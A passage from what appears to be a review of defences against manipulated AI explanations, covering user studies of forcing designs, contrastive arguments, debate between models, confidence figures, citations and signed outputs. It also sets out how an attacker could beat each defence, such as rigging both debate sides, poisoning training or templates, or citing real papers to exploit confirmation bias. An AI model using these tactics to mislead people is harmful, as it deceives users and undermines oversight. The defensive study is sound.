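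Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three defences on 199 crowd workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In one design, participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the recommendation immediately and with having no AI.

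| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Participant removed the ingredient the AI suggested | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Participant got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Participant made the whole swap the AI suggested | Not applicable | 30% | 26% |

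The fall from 64% to 48% was significant (p = 0.003), but the fall from 30% to 26% was not. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The table combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, so it doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. With these designs, the share of whole swaps that were right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. It rose from 3% to 6% among the rest, which could easily be chance.

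A more recent experiment suggests that answering before hearing an AI's advice gives people limited protection when the AI argues against their answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. They gave a first answer, then questioned an AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a correct first answer, and only 49% of those answers were still correct at the end. Every participant gave a first answer, so we can't tell how many more would have changed their minds without one.

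An attacker who controls only the explanation can't stop users from forming their own view first, but can write the explanation to answer their likely objection. In the drug example, the attacker could acknowledge that doctors often avoid co-trimoxazole with warfarin, then cite the invented trial as the reason to reconsider. A record of the doctor's first answer would still be useful, because the hospital could ask a colleague to review the cases in which a doctor switched to the tool's choice.

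### Arguments for and against

Si and colleagues also tested *contrastive explanations*. ChatGPT wrote one argument that a claim was true and another that it was false, and participants saw both side by side. On claims ChatGPT had judged wrongly, participants were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% when they saw only its verdict and explanation (p = 0.009). On claims it had judged correctly, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008).

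Participants who saw both arguments did not see which answer ChatGPT had chosen, and this may account for part of the improvement. Hiding the answer is harder in a product that has to recommend one.

Participants most often decided by comparing the strength of the two arguments. This was difficult with a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. One argument was for third place and the other for fifth, and someone who didn't know the answer had little reason to prefer either. In about 27% of the responses the researchers analysed, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to defend the other side. An attacker could remove that clue by asking for a strong argument for the wrong answer and a weak one for the right answer.

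*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar defence on 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of their four questions correctly. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

Reading both arguments made people less likely to move towards the model's answer. It also made them more accurate when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved after talking to the model. Neither group beat the model's own 75%. People who had read both arguments were also worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

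Participants in both experiments often caught mistakes because the AI contradicted itself. This was the most common reason (41%) that Si and colleagues' participants gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. A careful attacker would remove the contradictions, so people would probably catch fewer mistakes in text written to deceive them.

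### Debate between two models

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. A consultant assigned the wrong answer produces something close to an adversarial explanation, because it uses whatever arguments it can to persuade the judge of a falsehood.

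Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy with questions about science fiction stories that only the models could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after talking to a single consultant, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

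The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and selecting the one most likely to convince. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, because it helped wrong answers more than right ones, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because it helped the right side more. A defence needs to give right answers this advantage, but the judges in this part of the study were language models, so the result may not hold for people.

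Khan and colleagues used software to mark quotations that exactly matched the story, and told judges to trust only those. They say their results are limited to debates with verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story. Checking quotations was not enough to protect human judges from a consultant arguing alone. Judges' errors came most often from failing to get the consultant to produce the passages that mattered. A consultant could quote accurately but omit those passages, which an opponent in a debate could have supplied. This is a reason to doubt that checking citations alone would stop adversarial explanations.

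Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier experiments. Khan and colleagues took their starting figure from judges who had no help, while the other two studies asked the same people before and after.

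| Study | Debate | Single consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The effect of a single consultant depended heavily on whether its advice was right, which the average doesn't show. In the COVID-19 experiment, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Debate helped most clearly among people who shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Among sceptics, its advantage over the consultant was 4.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Each session took about 11 minutes, a long time to spend on one claim.

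The newest study, by Carro and colleagues, is thin evidence on its own that debate beats a single consultant. Accuracy in the debate group improved significantly (p = 0.028), but it started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused people into guessing. The final gap between debate and the consultant was about nine points, which is only around 1.2 standard errors for groups of 92 and 80 people, the sizes that fit the published percentages.

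Carro and colleagues got their best result, a rise in accuracy from 46% to 65%, by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to those who felt confident. Having people discuss the debate before they decided added nothing. A hospital could ask several doctors to vote on the riskiest cases, but it would have to pay for each doctor's time.

Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper but less reliable. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

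An attacker who knew about the debate would try to control both sides. If the same prompt template produced both arguments, one edit could strengthen the wrong side and weaken the right one, and the debate would still look fair. Debate therefore needs an opponent that the attacker can't influence.

### Confidence figures and source links

In one design, Buçinca and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence beside its explanation whenever the AI was unsure. People did no better with it than with the explanation alone. An attacker who writes the explanation can also make up the confidence figure. Separate software could calculate the figure and display it outside the explanation, but this would help only if the model was less confident when it was wrong.

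Source links did little for readers in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Some participants saw ChatGPT's explanation with citations to Wikipedia passages, along with the passages themselves. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, not significantly better than the 35% with the explanation alone, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim instead of one minute. People did better with the passages alone (54%), though this difference is also uncertain.

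The passages did raise the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts, from 59.5% to 78%. By the earlier formula for final errors, this nearly halves the number of wrong answers an attacker could defend, and rewriting the explanation afterwards can't undo the improvement.

In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, researching GPT-4's answers online made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Some participants had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what we already believe, could explain the result. An attacker could exploit this bias by citing a real paper on the right subject, so that a quick search would confirm that the paper exists and seem to confirm the answer too.

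### The cost when the AI is right

Suppose a defence raises users' accuracy by *g* percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is right. If the AI's error rate is *m*, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

$$m\,g > (1-m)\,l, \quad \text{that is, when } m > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

The table applies this to the experiments. The loss for Buçinca and colleagues is a rough estimate from their overall averages.

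| Defence | Compared with | Gain when the AI was wrong | Loss when the AI was right | AI error rate above which the defence helps overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs, choice of ingredient to remove (Buçinca and colleagues) | Recommendation shown immediately | 19 points | About 5 points | About 21% |
| Arguments for and against (Si and colleagues) | Verdict and explanation | 21 points | 14 points | 40% |
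| Wikipedia passages alone (Si and colleagues) | Verdict and explanation | 19 points | 8 points | 30% |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | A single consultant | 33 points | 14 points | 30% |

Few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. If a tool was wrong 5% of the time and people reacted as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing them arguments for and against would lower their overall accuracy by about 12 percentage points. They might trust such an accurate tool more and lose less accuracy, but we can't tell from the experiment.

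The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong drug does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the gain counts ten times as much, and the threshold for showing both arguments falls from 40% to about 6%. An attack also makes a defence more valuable. If the attacker persuaded everyone to accept every wrong answer, accuracy on those answers would fall from 35% to zero. Showing both arguments would then gain 56 points, and the threshold would fall from 40% to 20%, provided the attacker couldn't change those arguments too.

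It therefore makes sense to use the slower defences only when a mistake would be serious or someone suspects tampering. This is the most useful part of the proposal to adapt explanations to risk, and it doesn't require software to predict which users are gullible.

### Matching the defence to the attacker's route

Some technical defences avoid this drawback by keeping the attacker's text from reaching the user or by revealing that someone has changed the explanation. Each works against only some of the ways an attacker can reach the explanation.

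| Attacker's route | Technical defence | Would signing the model's output help? | What a debate would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text on its way to the screen | A signature from the model's provider | Yes | A separate connection for the opponent |
| Editing the prompt template | Comparison with an approved copy | No | A separate template for the opponent |
| Planting text in a document | Removal of hidden text | No | An opponent that hasn't read the document |
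| Altering the model's training | Comparison with trusted weights, if a copy exists | No | An opponent based on a different model |

For relays, *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes that the provider sign its responses. The provider uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the text has changed. Signing can't detect a poisoned model or an edited template.

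The firm would also need to check the signature on a system the attacker couldn't alter. If the financial assistant's web page reported whether the signature was valid, an attacker who controlled the page could display a false "verified" mark. Similarly, if citation-checking software ran before the text reached the attacker, the attacker could add an invented source and copy the "verified" label next to it.

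Asking doctors for their own answer before they see the tool's recommendation is a defence that doesn't depend on the attacker's route, as long as the attacker can't make the recommendation appear early. A hospital could combine this with a daily check of its live template against the approved copy, and have a separate model argue the other side only when a doctor switches to the tool's recommendation. Most decisions would then take little extra time. The experiments tested these measures one at a time, so they don't show how well the combination would work.
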